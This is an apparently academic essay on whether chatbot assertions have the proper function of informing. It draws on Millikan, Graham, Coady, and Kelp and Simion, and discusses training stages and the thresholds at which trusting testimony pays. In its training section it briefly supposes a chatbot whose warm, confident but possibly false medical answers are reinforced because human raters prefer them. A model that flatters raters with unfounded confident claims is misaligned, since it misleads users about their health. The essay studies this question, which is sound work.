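# Do Language Model Assertions Have the Proper Function of Informing, and How Does Training Set It?

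## What is a proper function?

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Companies use these models to build chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people ask about medicine, law, homework and much else. Most replies take the form of plain statements of fact. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can drink wine with a particular painkiller, and it replies, "This drug is safe with alcohol."

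That sentence seems to be for informing her, where informing means producing a true belief in a hearer or reader. It also continues a text much as a human writer would, and it may calm her down, earn a good rating, or keep her subscribed for another month. To call one of these effects the sentence's purpose and the rest by-products, we need a way to tell purposes from by-products.

The proper function of a thing is, roughly, an effect that past instances of it had and that helps explain why such things still exist. Ruth Millikan coined the term in a 1984 book and applied it to body parts, tools and words. Peter Graham applied it to assertion, the act of stating something as true, in *The Function of Assertion and Social Norms* (2019). Whether it fits a chatbot's statements depends partly on the details of the definition and partly on how developers train the model.

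### Graham's definition

Graham's working definition has three parts. A thing X in a system S has doing F as a proper function if and only if:

1. X does F in S.
2. Doing F benefits S.
3. X persists in S because doing F benefits S.

The standard example is the heart. Hearts pump blood, which keeps an animal alive, and hearts still exist because pumping kept earlier animals alive long enough to have young. So pumping blood meets all three conditions. A heart also thumps as regularly as it pumps, and the noise can even help its owner, since a doctor may hear a fault in it. But hearts don't exist because they thump, so the noise fails the last condition and is a side effect. Holding up glasses is likewise a side effect of noses, and *the strangeness of functions* gives the example of zebra stripes entertaining safari guests.

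The benefit condition was a later addition. Graham adopted it in *Warrant, functions, history* (2014) because of a case about clay. Certain clay crystals build up into dams in streams, and the dams stop the clay from washing away, so more crystals form. The crystals exist because they build dams, yet it sounds wrong to say that dam-building is what they are for. Graham thinks this is because a dam benefits nothing, since neither the crystals nor the dam can fare well or badly. The condition requires an account of what a benefit is, which he leaves open.

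This part of the definition is awkward for language models, because a file of numbers on a server is not obviously something that can fare well or badly either. When Graham applies the definition to assertion, however, the system is a speaker together with a hearer, and both benefit. The woman with the painkiller can certainly benefit from a true answer, but it is much less clear what would take the place of the speaker's benefit when the speaker is a chatbot.

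A malformed heart cannot pump, so it seems to fail the first condition, yet it is still supposed to pump. Graham answers this problem by distinguishing a type (hearts) from its tokens (individual hearts). Pumping became the function of the type because past tokens pumped. A malformed heart has that function because it belongs to the type, even though it cannot perform it.

A sentence, too, can have a proper function that it fails to perform. Suppose the answer about the painkiller is false and the woman ends up in hospital. The answer failed to inform her, but that does not show that answers of its kind have some other function, any more than a heart attack shows that hearts are not for pumping. A list of chatbot errors, however long, cannot by itself settle whether chatbot answers have the function of informing. But Graham points out in *Testimonial Entitlement and the Function of Comprehension*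 (2010) that a type cannot have a proper function if all its tokens have always failed at it, because there would be no past successes to explain why the type persists.

An item can also fail to have its usual effect without malfunctioning. A car on a garage lift may be in perfect order although it is taking nobody anywhere. For Graham, an item functions normally when it works the way its predecessors worked when they had the effect that kept the type going, and normal conditions are the circumstances in which they had that effect. A chatbot that gives last year's correct advice about a drug whose label changed yesterday might likewise be functioning normally, but outside normal conditions. A chatbot that makes up a reassuring answer might be malfunctioning, or it might be doing exactly what kept answers of that sort in circulation. We can't tell which from the answer alone, without knowing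 the history behind it.

### Other things people call functions

"Function" has several more familiar senses, and an argument about chatbots can slide from one to another without anyone noticing.

A proper function requires a track record, whereas a designed function requires only that a thing's makers intend it to do something. Watches have the designed function of telling the time because watchmakers intend them to tell it. Many inventions never did what their inventors wanted, but they still had designed functions. Similarly, a developer can give a chatbot the designed function of informing on its first day, before any reader has learned anything from it.

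A person can also use a thing for a purpose of their own on one occasion. In Graham's example, someone puts a stapler in a doorway to keep the door ajar. Speakers often use sentences this way. A man may tell a friend that a drug is safe with alcohol to comfort her, to win a bet or to poison her. His purpose doesn't change what the sentence is for, just as propping a door doesn't change what staplers are for.

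The causal-role function of a part is its contribution to something that the larger system can do. For instance, a group of connections inside a language model might help keep verbs in agreement with their subjects. Engineers who want to know how the model works have good reason to look for such contributions. But a causal-role function does not explain why the part is there, and a part that loses the capacity also loses the function, even though a broken coffee maker, for example, is still for making coffee. Millikan's main complaint in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) is that accounts of function that leave out history deal badly with items that cannot perform their functions.

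These senses often coincide. Driving screws is a screwdriver's designed function, its proper function, and usually what its owner wants from it. For AI systems the senses may well differ, so *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes using deployment functions instead, meaning whatever people design, release or use a system to do, regardless of how they trained it.

### Where the feedback comes from

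An effect can explain why a thing persists only if some process leads from the effect back to the thing. Graham calls this process a feedback mechanism, and his definition doesn't specify which kind it must be.

Biological reproduction is the best-known kind. Birds eat the brown beetles on a green plant and miss the green ones, so after some generations most of the beetles are green. Learning is another kind. A child tries different ways of tying a shoelace and keeps the one that holds the shoe on. The child need not understand why it works, or even notice that they are learning. Manufacture works similarly. People model new screwdrivers on earlier ones because the earlier ones drove in screws, and they would stop if screwdrivers no longer did. The last kind is self-maintenance. A heart pumps blood, which keeps the body alive, and the living body replaces the heart's cells, so today's heart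 exists partly because of what it did last year.

The last case matters because it involves no competition. Many theorists hold that functions require selection among variants, with some hearts or habits winning out over others, but Graham does not. Buller had already distinguished strong and weak versions of the historical theory, which differ over the role of selection, and argued for the weak one. The philosopher Justin Garson takes a middle position that keeps selection but drops reproduction. Neurons in a brain leave no offspring, but some survive because of what they do while others disappear, and Garson thinks that is enough to give them functions. Graham (2023), in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, has since come to prefer a theory that requires no competition, on which a part gets its function by helping to maintain a self-organising whole that in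 turn maintains the part. He notes that the whole could in principle be an android or a society.

A short history can be enough to give something a function. Philosophers often test theories of function on Swampman, an exact copy of a living person created when lightning strikes a log in a swamp. On Graham's view, nothing in Swampman has a function at first, because nothing in him has yet had an effect that explains its presence. His heart acquires a function once it has kept him alive for a while. So the short history of language models, months of training and perhaps a year or two of use, is not in itself an objection to their assertions having a function.

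Being new doesn't prevent a chatbot's sentence from having a function either. The ability to learn has the function of fitting behaviour to circumstances in ways that benefit the learner, and Graham, following Millikan, holds that what this ability produces can have a derived function from the start. If something similar is true of models, an answer about a drug released last week could have a function even though nobody has given that answer before.

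### How developers shape a model

The candidates for such feedback in a language model are the stages of its training and use. A model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the usual order of the stages and notes that in practice they overlap and repeat.

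Next-token training, or pre-training, comes first and uses by far the most text. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token in a piece of human writing, and the training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the text reads "This drug is safe with alcohol" and the model gave "alcohol" a probability of 0.2 after "with", the loss is about 1.61. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. At 0.5, the loss would be about 0.69. Whether the drug is actually safe does not affect the loss. Training continues for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples, and produces what developers call a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet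 good at conversation. Given the woman's question, it might well continue with more questions like it.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a base model to respond to requests. Developers collect instructions with suitable replies and adjust the model's weights to make similar replies more likely.

In human feedback training, people compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a separate network, the reward model, trains on thousands of these comparisons until it can predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, within limits that preserve the model's command of language. Some developers leave out the reward model and adjust the weights directly from the comparisons,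 a method called direct preference optimisation. If raters prefer a warm, confident "This drug is safe with alcohol" to a fussy paragraph about dosage, training makes warm, confident answers more common.

A correctness reward scores an answer by checking whether it is correct, not by how much someone likes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers using such rewards for tasks like mathematics and programming, where wrong answers are easy to catch. For the painkiller example, they would need something to check the answer against, such as the official label.

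The last stage is release and use. Developers combine one or more models with other software to make a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access, content processing and other software. Developers then watch how people use the product, collect complaints and ratings, and update it, often by further fine-tuning.

Actual training is more complicated than this. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents a fully open model with 16 billion parameters (weights). Its developers used pre-training, a middle stage of further training, an extension to longer texts, fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning aimed at following instructions, and then distillation with several other models as teachers. After so many stages, the model may give a particular answer because of a sentence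 on the web, a rater's preference, another model's tendencies, or a mixture of these that nobody can now separate.

The dispute about selection also applies to language model training. Human feedback training is much like the child with the shoelace, in that the model produces various answers, and some become more frequent because of how they scored. In next-token training, answers don't compete this way; the program keeps correcting one set of weights. A theorist who insists on variants may therefore find functions in human feedback training but not in next-token training, whereas Graham can allow both if the rest of his definition holds. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) distinguish the stages for a different reason. In *AI assertion*, they argue that models fresh from pre-training lack descriptive functions (the function of producing outputs that fit how things are), while models fine-tuned for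 correctness may have them.

### What might have the function

So far "the sentence" has stood for several things, at least three of which could have the function of informing: the form of words, the model's tendency to produce it, and the output on the woman's screen.

Millikan argues that people have kept making statements in the indicative mood, the grammar we use to say that something is so, because hearers often enough got true beliefs from them. A chatbot's output has the same grammar and vocabulary, and it may have the same function simply because it is another copy of that form. That would tell us about English but rather little about the chatbot. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) makes a similar distinction about meaning. It separates the question of whether "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is a proper English sentence when Claude, Anthropic's chatbot,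 produces it from the question of what sort of system Claude is. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) likewise distinguishes theories of how words and sentences come to have meaning from theories of how a system's inner states do.

The trained disposition to answer as the model does is stored in the model's weights and has its own, much shorter history. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein treat training as the counterpart of natural selection, so a configuration of weights gets its function from the part it played in reducing the loss. The function therefore depends heavily on what the loss measured. If the loss measured the match with human text, matching human text is the first candidate for the function, and anyone who claims the function is informing has to show that informing helps explain the match.

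The product persists for yet another kind of reason. A company keeps a chatbot running, and builds the next one on its model, because enough people come back to it. This is feedback by manufacture, as with screwdrivers, and it favours whatever brings people back.

An answer for one of these need not hold for the others. When a telephone swindler tells pensioners that their savings are safe, he uses the indicative mood, which may well have the function of informing. But his habit of saying this persists because it brings in money, and the firm that employs him stays in business for the same reason. In the painkiller case, the form of words could have the function of informing, while the disposition persists because raters liked calm answers and the product persists because it is useful for writing emails. The disposition could also have the function of informing when the product does not.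 For example, a developer might reward a model only for medical answers that match the official label, and then sell it inside a game.

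## Why think human assertion is for informing?

The telephone swindler's sentences have the function of informing only if human assertion has it. That isn't obvious, because people lie, boast, flatter and pass on nonsense. The main argument that assertion is for informing starts from a thought experiment about speakers who never tell the truth.

### Coady's Martians

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady described the case in his book *Testimony* (1992), building on a 1973 paper. Suppose we land on Mars and learn to translate the local language. The Martians have words to name and describe the things around them. But whenever they tell one another about something out of sight, what they say is false, even when the speaker is well placed to know better. For example, one Martian tells another that the river has flooded, and we can see from our ship that it hasn't.

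Coady argued that a Martian would have four reasons not to rely on such reports. Every report he checks turns out to be false. Acting on reports keeps getting him into trouble. He knows that his own reports are worthless, and for all he knows he is typical. On matters he can't check, his neighbours tell him very different things. Coady concluded that the Martians could not really have a practice of reporting, by which he meant asserting things that the audience can't verify on the spot. More generally, he concluded that any practice of reporting must be mostly reliable.

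Graham thinks that this argument lacks a premise and proves less than Coady wanted. Coady explains why Martians would stop believing reports, but not why they would stop making them. With the missing step put in, the argument goes like this:

1. If everyone's reports are always false, nobody has any reason to accept them.
2. A central reason for making reports is to get others to believe them.
3. If nobody accepts reports, speakers have no reason to expect that making them will get anyone to believe anything. (This is Graham's addition.)
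4. So if nobody accepts reports, speakers will stop making them.

The contrapositive of the argument is that if people make reports, not all of those reports are false. This is much weaker than Coady's moral, since it is logically compatible with a community in which only one report in fifty is true. It also leaves open how often speakers must be right for hearers to keep listening.

The argument also concerns what speakers with ordinary motives would do. The Martians might keep making false reports as a game or out of politeness, but no longer in order to be believed. The added premise assumes that speakers notice and care when nobody believes them. A chatbot doesn't stop answering when its users stop believing it. If anyone reacts to that disbelief, it is probably the developers, who can retrain or withdraw the model.

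### Millikan's argument

The surviving part of Coady's argument is that speakers and hearers both need something to gain. Millikan's 1984 book had started from a similar idea. She supposes that a language device, such as a word or a grammatical form, normally keeps spreading only because it serves some stable function. On her view, speakers keep using the device only as long as hearers keep responding to it in a stable way, and hearers keep responding only if they benefit often enough.

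Millikan applies this to the indicative mood. A woman might tell her neighbour, "The chemist shuts at six," because she wants him to believe it. He does, so he gets there in time. If sentences of this kind never left anyone with a true belief, hearers would stop forming beliefs in response to them, and speakers would then have no reason to utter them. Even liars would stop, since nobody would believe them. So hearers respond because true beliefs benefit them, speakers speak because hearers respond, and the habit continues because the resulting beliefs are true often enough. Millikan calls producing true beliefs in hearers the stabilising function of the indicative mood, meaning the effect that keeps speakers using it and hearers responding to it in the same way.

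False beliefs can also benefit a hearer. A coach who exaggerates a runner's chances may help her run faster. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, whom Graham quotes in support of Millikan, regards such cases as marginal, because genuine and relevant information is what makes communication worthwhile for receivers.

This threatened collapse alone doesn't show that true belief is the function of assertion. Assertion would also die out if people had no breath to speak with, but nobody thinks its function is to use up breath. Breath only enables people to talk, while true belief is what hearers get out of responding and so explains why they listen.

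Millikan treats other moods in the same way. Imperatives persist because hearers comply often enough, and questions persist because the answers inform the person who asked. Speakers don't need to understand any of this. In a passage quoted in *Evolution, communication and the proper function of language* (Origgi and Sperber, 2000), she says that producing true beliefs could be a function of speakers' acts even if the speakers had no concept of a belief. A child can learn, without any theory of why, that telling people where the biscuits are gets good results.

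### From grammar to the act of asserting

Assertion is something people do, usually but not always in the indicative mood. A rhetorical question can also have the force of an assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2007) gives the example of someone asking whether Switzerland isn't a peace-loving nation.

Graham argues that Millikan's reasoning carries over to the act of asserting, because it depends on what speakers and hearers get from each other and not on the form of the sentence. Assertion then fits his three-part definition: it produces true beliefs in hearers, those beliefs benefit both parties, and assertion persists because of that benefit. Hearers benefit by getting the information itself. For speakers, Graham collects other writers' suggestions that people who supply useful information gain status, allies, closer friendships, better cooperation and sometimes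 a mate.

Graham is less sure which feedback process is responsible. Learning surely plays a part, since a speaker whose assertion produces the belief she wanted will try the same thing again. Self-maintenance may also play a part, because talking to one another helps us get by, and so may something like manufacture, if we think of ways of speaking as tools. He calls this a difficult empirical question. He can leave it open because people plainly do keep talking and listening, so some process must sustain the practice. For a new kind of speaker, we would first have to show that the right kind of feedback exists.

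Biologists reason in much the same way about animals. In *Animal Signals* (2003), John Maynard Smith and David Harper start from the fact that a signal changes what its receiver does. If responding didn't benefit receivers on average, they would stop. So the signal must carry information that matters to the receiver, and the information must be correct often enough for natural selection to favour animals that respond to it. Graham's example is the waggle dance, which a honeybee uses to direct her hive mates to food. The hive mates gain because they find the food, the dancer gains because her relatives eat, and the dance persists because it is accurate.

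This version of the argument appeals to selection where Coady's appeals to motives, since bees don't weigh reasons for distrusting a dance. The comparison makes it easier to believe that the pattern of argument is sound, and suggests that it doesn't depend on anyone having intentions. But the comparison doesn't show how much of human talk fits the pattern, because people use assertions for many more purposes than bees use dances.

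### What else could assertion be for?

A common objection is that speakers have many purposes, such as informing, comforting, deceiving, or just filling a silence. So perhaps an assertion is for whatever the speaker wants it for, and assertion in general is for nothing in particular. Graham replies that one person's purpose on one occasion doesn't change what a thing is for, as with the stapler in the doorway.

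Speakers' purposes do matter in aggregate, though. If speakers didn't usually get what they wanted from asserting, they would stop, so Graham accepts that satisfying speakers is one of assertion's functions. But speakers can't keep getting what they want unless hearers keep believing them, and he argues that this requires speakers to aim at producing true beliefs often enough. If Millikan is right that speakers need no concept of belief, however, they may not have to aim at this. It should be enough that their assertions tend to produce true beliefs, whatever the speakers intend.

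Another objection is that assertion can succeed without producing true belief, so it is hard to see how true belief could be what assertion is for. On the theory of communication that began with the philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker who asserts something intends the hearer to believe it and to recognise that intention. Communication succeeds once the hearer recognises the intention. If a man tells his sister that their train is late, and she understands him perfectly but doesn't believe him, he has still communicated. Asserting may require even less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one might assert that the station is closed without telling anybody, because the person one was addressing had already left the room.

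Graham answers that the objection confuses what communication consists in with what it is for. In one sense, the man succeeded as soon as his sister understood him, but this is like succeeding in posting a letter, which doesn't explain why people post letters. The function of assertion must be an effect that explains why people keep making assertions and why hearers bother to work out what speakers intend, and recognizing the speaker's intention doesn't explain either by itself. The linguist Stephen Levinson, whose textbook sets out the Gricean view, also suggests that nearly all languages have declarative sentences because people have a particular need to convey information.

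Origgi and Sperber offer a more developed alternative that accepts Millikan's theory of proper functions but rejects her account of language. Millikan thinks that understanding a statement normally just is coming to believe it, much as seeing a cup is coming to believe that a cup is there. Origgi and Sperber think that a hearer first works out what the speaker means, using the words as evidence, and only then decides whether to believe it.

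Origgi and Sperber conclude that the function of words and grammatical forms is to give evidence of the speaker's meaning. Suppose a man turns down a dinner invitation by saying, "I have eaten." This would be literally true if he had eaten a single peanut, but he means that he has eaten enough not to want dinner, and the hearer has to infer this from the words and the occasion. Similarly, the word "now" can cover a minute, a few days or many years. The same words therefore lead to different beliefs on different occasions, or to no belief if the hearer distrusts the speaker. But the hearer decodes the words in the same way every time, and Origgi and Sperber conclude that words and grammatical forms have lasted because of this dependable early step.

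They also worry about deception. Creatures who automatically believed whatever they heard would be like people under hypnosis, and speakers could exploit them at will. Humans are selective about what they believe, trusting friends more than strangers and strangers more than rivals.

Graham finds two mistakes in the argument about dependable effects. The first is to equate functions with dependable effects. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, though hardly any do, and hearts dependably make a thumping sound, though that is not their function. The second is to treat the two proposals as competitors. A heart pumps blood by beating and carries away waste by pumping blood, and all of these can be its functions. In the same way, an assertion can produce a true belief by giving evidence of what the speaker means.

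This reply seems to me broadly right, though it concedes a good deal. Origgi and Sperber may well be right about individual words. The word "now", for example, is probably for indicating what time the speaker has in mind, not for producing true beliefs by itself. But it is hard to see why people would keep decoding sentences if they never learned anything from them, and Sperber's own view that receivers benefit only from genuine information also suggests that sentences are for informing. The worry about hypnosis counts more against Millikan's picture of understanding than against this function, since hearers who filter what they hear end up with a larger share of true beliefs. If sentences were only for giving evidence of a speaker's meaning, chatbots would be a strange case, because it is unclear whether anyone means anything by their output.

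Researchers such as Robin Dunbar and Robbins Burling think that language evolved mainly to help our ancestors manage social relationships in larger groups. A last objection is that assertion is therefore for bonding and not for informing. Graham points out that Dunbar doesn't draw this conclusion. Dunbar thinks language helped people bond by letting them exchange information about one another, such as who cheats and who can be trusted. Bonding is then a more distant effect of informing, as nourishment is of swallowing. The origin of language also doesn't settle what assertion is for now, because things gain and lose functions over time, as feathers have.

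Graham's answer works best for gossip that people go on to use. A false rumour about a common enemy may bring two people together just as well as a true one, and then the bonding doesn't come from informing. So bonding and informing may be partly separate functions, sometimes served by different statements.

### True belief or knowledge?

Kelp and Simion accept nearly all of this. Their definition of function closely resembles Graham's, and they describe the argument he takes from Millikan as largely convincing. But in *Sharing Knowledge* (2021), they argue that the function of assertion is to generate knowledge in hearers, not merely true belief, a view Kelp had proposed in *Assertion* (2018).

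Simion makes the clearest case for the stronger function in *Knowledge-First Epistemology*, where she discusses inquiry in general and counts assertion as part of it. She holds that practices tend to aim at the most valuable result they can achieve. Driving aims at getting us to our destination in a reasonable time, not at teleporting us there, which is impossible, or at getting us an inch short of it, which is worth less. Knowledge, she argues, is worth more than true belief without knowledge. It is also easy to get, since we can usually open our eyes or listen to what people tell us, whereas certainty and full understanding take much more work.

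True belief without knowledge, by contrast, requires odd circumstances. Simion imagines looking at a hologram of a computer on a desk and concluding that there is a computer on the desk. There happens to be a real one elsewhere on the desk, so the belief is true, but only by luck. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, agree that such beliefs aren't knowledge, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* traces their agreement back to Plato.

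The two accounts differ on assertions that are true by luck. Suppose the woman with the painkiller asks the man at the next table whether she can drink wine with it. He has no idea, so he secretly tosses a coin and tells her confidently that the drug is safe with alcohol. He happens to be right. She now has a true belief, so his assertion did what assertions are for by Graham's definition. It failed by Kelp and Simion's, because she doesn't know that the drug is safe with alcohol.

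Graham can still find fault with the man's answer, because in his terms a thing can perform its function without functioning normally. His example is a diseased heart that pumps only because someone stimulates it artificially, and he could say the same about the coin toss. In a passage that Ichikawa (2024) quotes in *Prescriptive and Evaluative Norms of Assertion*, Kelp and Simion hold that an assertion is good if and only if it has the disposition to generate knowledge in hearers by functioning normally in normal conditions. An answer from a coin toss has no such disposition. So both sides can find fault with the man, but they differ over whether the woman got what assertion is for.

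The history of assertion offers little that would settle whether its function is to produce knowledge or just true belief. The woman can drink her wine safely whether she knows or is merely lucky, so the benefit that evening is the same. Luck of this kind doesn't last. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has one chance in 1,024 of getting ten right in a row. Sources that people have reason to keep consulting are therefore usually right for some better reason, and Simion herself thinks that true belief is knowledge in the vast majority of cases. But if the two almost always occur together, the past can't easily show which of them kept assertion going. Her argument has to rely on the greater value of knowledge, but a proper function depends on which effect explains why the thing persists, not on which effect is best.

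The distinction between true belief and knowledge may matter more for a chatbot. A chatbot might say that a certain painkiller is safe with alcohol because people often write that about painkillers, and it might be right about this one. It would then have informed its user, since she would have a true belief. Whether she would also have knowledge depends on how closely the chatbot's answers follow the facts about particular drugs.

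Ichikawa objects that there was no need to choose between true belief and knowledge, because many effects of assertion could meet Kelp and Simion's conditions for a function. If producing true beliefs meets them, then Millikan and Graham are right by Kelp and Simion's own standard, even if producing knowledge meets them too. Kelp and Simion raise the possibility of further functions in a footnote, but they simply assume that generating knowledge is the only epistemic one, roughly the only one concerned with knowledge and belief.

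He illustrates the problem using a sweater that is warm but unflattering. Sweaters plausibly have two functions, keeping people warm and making them look good. Kelp and Simion say that a good member of a kind is one disposed to perform the kind's function. This rule makes the sweater good, because it keeps people warm, and also not good, because it doesn't make them look good. We can avoid the contradiction by saying that the sweater is good with respect to warmth and bad with respect to looks, but then there is no single standard for a good sweater, or for a good assertion.

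Ichikawa suggests that assertion may have several other functions, including expressing what speakers believe, building social ties, settling questions and getting people to act together. In *Directing Thought*, Schiller proposes replacing informing with a different function, which is to signal that others can rely on the speaker to act as though something is true, and to encourage the same reliability in them. On Ichikawa's reasoning, assertion could have this function as well as that of informing.

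Graham is sure that assertion has other functions, so he can accept most of this. But a statement can then perform one function and fail at another. For example, a man who tells a frightened friend that her test results will be fine may strengthen their friendship and keep her trust for a while, but leave her with a false belief.

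## How truthful must speakers be?

Assertion still has the function of informing when a man comforts a frightened friend with a falsehood. But if people only told one another comforting falsehoods, hearers would learn to ignore what they were told, as Coady's Martians would. Somewhere between these extremes, believing what people say stops being worthwhile.

Graham requires only that assertions produce true beliefs "often enough", and he points out that this can mean very different rates for different things. Hardly any sperm fertilise an egg, even when they are healthy and conditions are ideal. Hearts pump nearly all the time, and natural selection eliminated the less reliable ones. The difference seems to depend on how much a success helps the animal and how much a failure harms it. One successful sperm can produce offspring and a failed one does almost no harm, but an animal dies if its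 heart stops for ten minutes. The required rate for assertion should therefore depend on how much hearers gain from true beliefs and lose from false ones.

### A threshold for belief

Suppose a walker asks people in a village whether the hut on the mountain pass is open. If he believes someone who tells him that it's open, and it is, he gets a bed for the night, which is worth 1 to him. If he believes it and the hut is shut, he spends the night in the cold, which costs him 4. If he ignores what people tell him, he stays in the village and neither gains nor loses. Where p is the probability that what he hears is true, believing it is worth, on average:

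p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

This is above zero only when p is above 0.8, so he benefits from believing the villagers only if they are right more than 80% of the time. Suppose they are right 75% of the time. Out of 100 assertions, he gains 75 from the 75 true ones and loses 100 from the 25 false ones. He loses 0.25 per assertion on average, so he would do better to ignore them.

Now suppose he can spot half of the falsehoods without rejecting any truths. Perhaps some villagers tell him that the hut is open and then mention that they haven't been up there since August. He still gains 75 from the truths but loses only 50 from the falsehoods he believes, an average gain of 0.25 per assertion. Listening to the villagers is now worthwhile, even though they are no more truthful than before.

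For any gain G and loss L, believing pays when:

p > L / (G + L)

If the hearer spots some of the falsehoods, only the rest can harm him, so L falls by the fraction he spots. For the walker, spotting half of them lowers the threshold from 80% to about 67%.

How often a speaker must be right depends on the stakes. If a bad restaurant is as unpleasant as a good one is pleasant, a friend's recommendations are worth following as long as they are right more than half the time. If a night in hospital is 99 times as bad as a glass of wine is good, the woman with the painkiller needs a source that is right more than 99% of the time. A prospector who values one gold strike more than 49 wasted trips should follow up rumours even if only one in fifty is true. Coady's argument did not rule out a practice this unreliable, and among prospectors it might even last.

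So there is no single rate of truth at which assertion as a whole keeps its function. People can sensibly believe a neighbour about restaurants and ignore the same neighbour about drugs. A high rate isn't always enough. If the hut is open nine days out of ten, a villager who always says it's open will be right 90% of the time, but the walker could have assumed it was open without asking. Hearers also can't observe the rate directly. Over twenty assertions, a speaker who is right 80% of the time gets sixteen right and one who is right 75% of the time gets fifteen, a difference hardly anyone would notice. A practice might therefore stay below its threshold for quite a while before people gave up on it.

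### Accuracy, sincerity and lies

The walker's sums depend on accuracy (saying what is true), not sincerity (saying what one believes). A villager who sincerely but wrongly tells him that the hut is open does him the same harm as a liar. And a villager who believes the hut is shut, and says it is open to mislead him, still informs him if the hut opened that morning. Sincerity matters because people are usually right about everyday things, so a community that mostly says what it believes will mostly say what is true.

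The function also doesn't require accuracy on every occasion. In a passage that Graham quotes, Millikan writes that a language device survives with its function unchanged only if it does what it is for on a "critical mass" of occasions. A lie isn't one of those occasions, but it works only because there are enough of them. The walker believes the liar because most of what people have told him about mountain huts was true.

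A single lie also does very little damage to the practice. If 900 out of 1,000 assertions are true and one honest speaker lies instead, the rate falls from 90% to 89.9%. The liar gets the whole benefit of the lie, while everyone who relies on assertion shares the harm of slightly less reliable speech. Every speaker is in this position, so it is not obvious why lies don't push the rate below the threshold.

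### The stability problem

Hearers benefit from accurate information, but speakers benefit from influencing hearers, and an accurate statement isn't always the best way to do that. If too many speakers choose influence over accuracy, the practice of assertion collapses. Graham calls this the stability problem.

The problem arises when the sender does better if the receiver gets it wrong, as when a predator imitates the mating signal of its prey. We should then expect false signals to become more common and more receivers to ignore them. But two parties can be at odds and still both gain from a true signal. A gazelle that has seen a cheetah makes high, conspicuous leaps. The cheetah relies on surprise, so it avoids a useless chase, and the gazelle doesn't have to run.

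People are in this position fairly often. A man selling a car with a failing gearbox wants the buyer to think the gearbox is fine. Yet people still buy used cars and ask the sellers about them. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed four main explanations of why human assertion has survived such conflicts of interest: common interest, vigilance, reputation, and social norms backed by punishment.

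### Common interest

Millikan thinks speakers' and hearers' interests coincide often enough that the problem hardly arises. If a friend has offered to pick you up from the airport, you will tell her the right arrival time, because a lie would leave you waiting. Parents have a similar reason to tell their children the truth about roads and hot stoves. On this view, telling the truth is like driving on the right. Most people do it because it suits them as long as others do too.

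The comparison with driving recalls David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which treats speaking a language as taking part in a convention, a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it and prefer to do so if others do. Lewis first described this as a convention of truthfulness, and later as one of truthfulness and trust, in which speakers try not to say things that are false in the language and hearers tend to believe them. Another sound could have meant what "hut" means. The word has its meaning in a community, roughly, because people there use it truthfully in that sense and trust others to do the same.

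Lewis and Millikan agree that truth-telling and belief support each other. But Lewis's truthfulness is closer to sincerity than to accuracy because it concerns what speakers try to do, while Millikan's function depends on whether hearers end up with true beliefs. Lewis's convention also relies on people's expectations and preferences about one another, whereas Millikan thinks a practice can persist because of its effects even if nobody has a view about why. And Lewis was mainly explaining how a population comes to speak one language rather than another, not what its statements are for.

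Neither account does much to explain why people with conflicting interests don't lie. A driver who switches to the left while everyone else keeps right is likely to crash, so he has a strong reason to conform. A liar, however, benefits from other people's truthfulness, because the more truthful they are, the more readily he is believed. Speakers have the driver's kind of reason to tell the truth only when they would lose by misleading the hearer.

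How common such cases are is an empirical question, and Graham admits that he can't show Millikan is wrong about it. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that other people's interests often overlap with ours but rarely coincide exactly. They add that a speaker who only wants a certain effect should say whatever is most likely to produce it, true or false. But they allow that if a truth and a lie would work equally well, the truth is usually easier to manage.

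### Vigilance

Sperber and colleagues argue that hearers protect themselves through epistemic vigilance, a set of mental mechanisms for detecting signs that others are misinforming them. They compare it to walking down a crowded street. We trust strangers not to walk into us, but we also monitor where they're going, mostly without noticing that we do it, and we pay more attention when someone seems drunk or aggressive. This trust depends on vigilance and would be blind without it.

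Some of this filtering starts early. Graham describes experiments in which adults called a cup a dog in front of small children. Sixteen-month-olds paid more attention to these adults than to adults who named things correctly, and eighteen-month-olds sometimes corrected them. By three or four, children prefer information from people who have been right before. Adults also check whether a story contradicts itself or conflicts with what they already know. Graham thinks that understanding people's assertions might not reliably give us true beliefs if we accepted everything, but that it does when combined with filtering, and that the purpose of filtering is to make it reliable. In the walker's case, filtering changed the average result from a loss to a gain.

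That result depends on how many falsehoods hearers can spot. Michaelian's *The Evolution of Testimony* reviews research on lie detection and finds that people distinguish lies from truths about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, partly because they look for the wrong signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. But of 46 studies that tested this, only five found that liars look away more than truthful people do, six found the opposite, and 35 found no relationship.

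Vigilance gives little help to a hearer this poor at spotting lies. Suppose the walker correctly judges 54% of the truths and 54% of the falsehoods he hears, and acts only on what he judges to be true. The villagers then need to be right about 77% of the time, instead of 80%, for him to gain by listening.

Michaelian also thinks the experiments with children show less than they seem to. In most of them, the children either saw that the speaker was wrong or already had reason to distrust the speaker. In one, the experimenters told children that a puppet was a big liar. Three-year-olds tended to believe the puppet anyway, while children of four and over concluded that the opposite of what it said was true. This shows that older children can use a warning about a speaker, but it doesn't show that they can recognize when to distrust a speaker without being warned.

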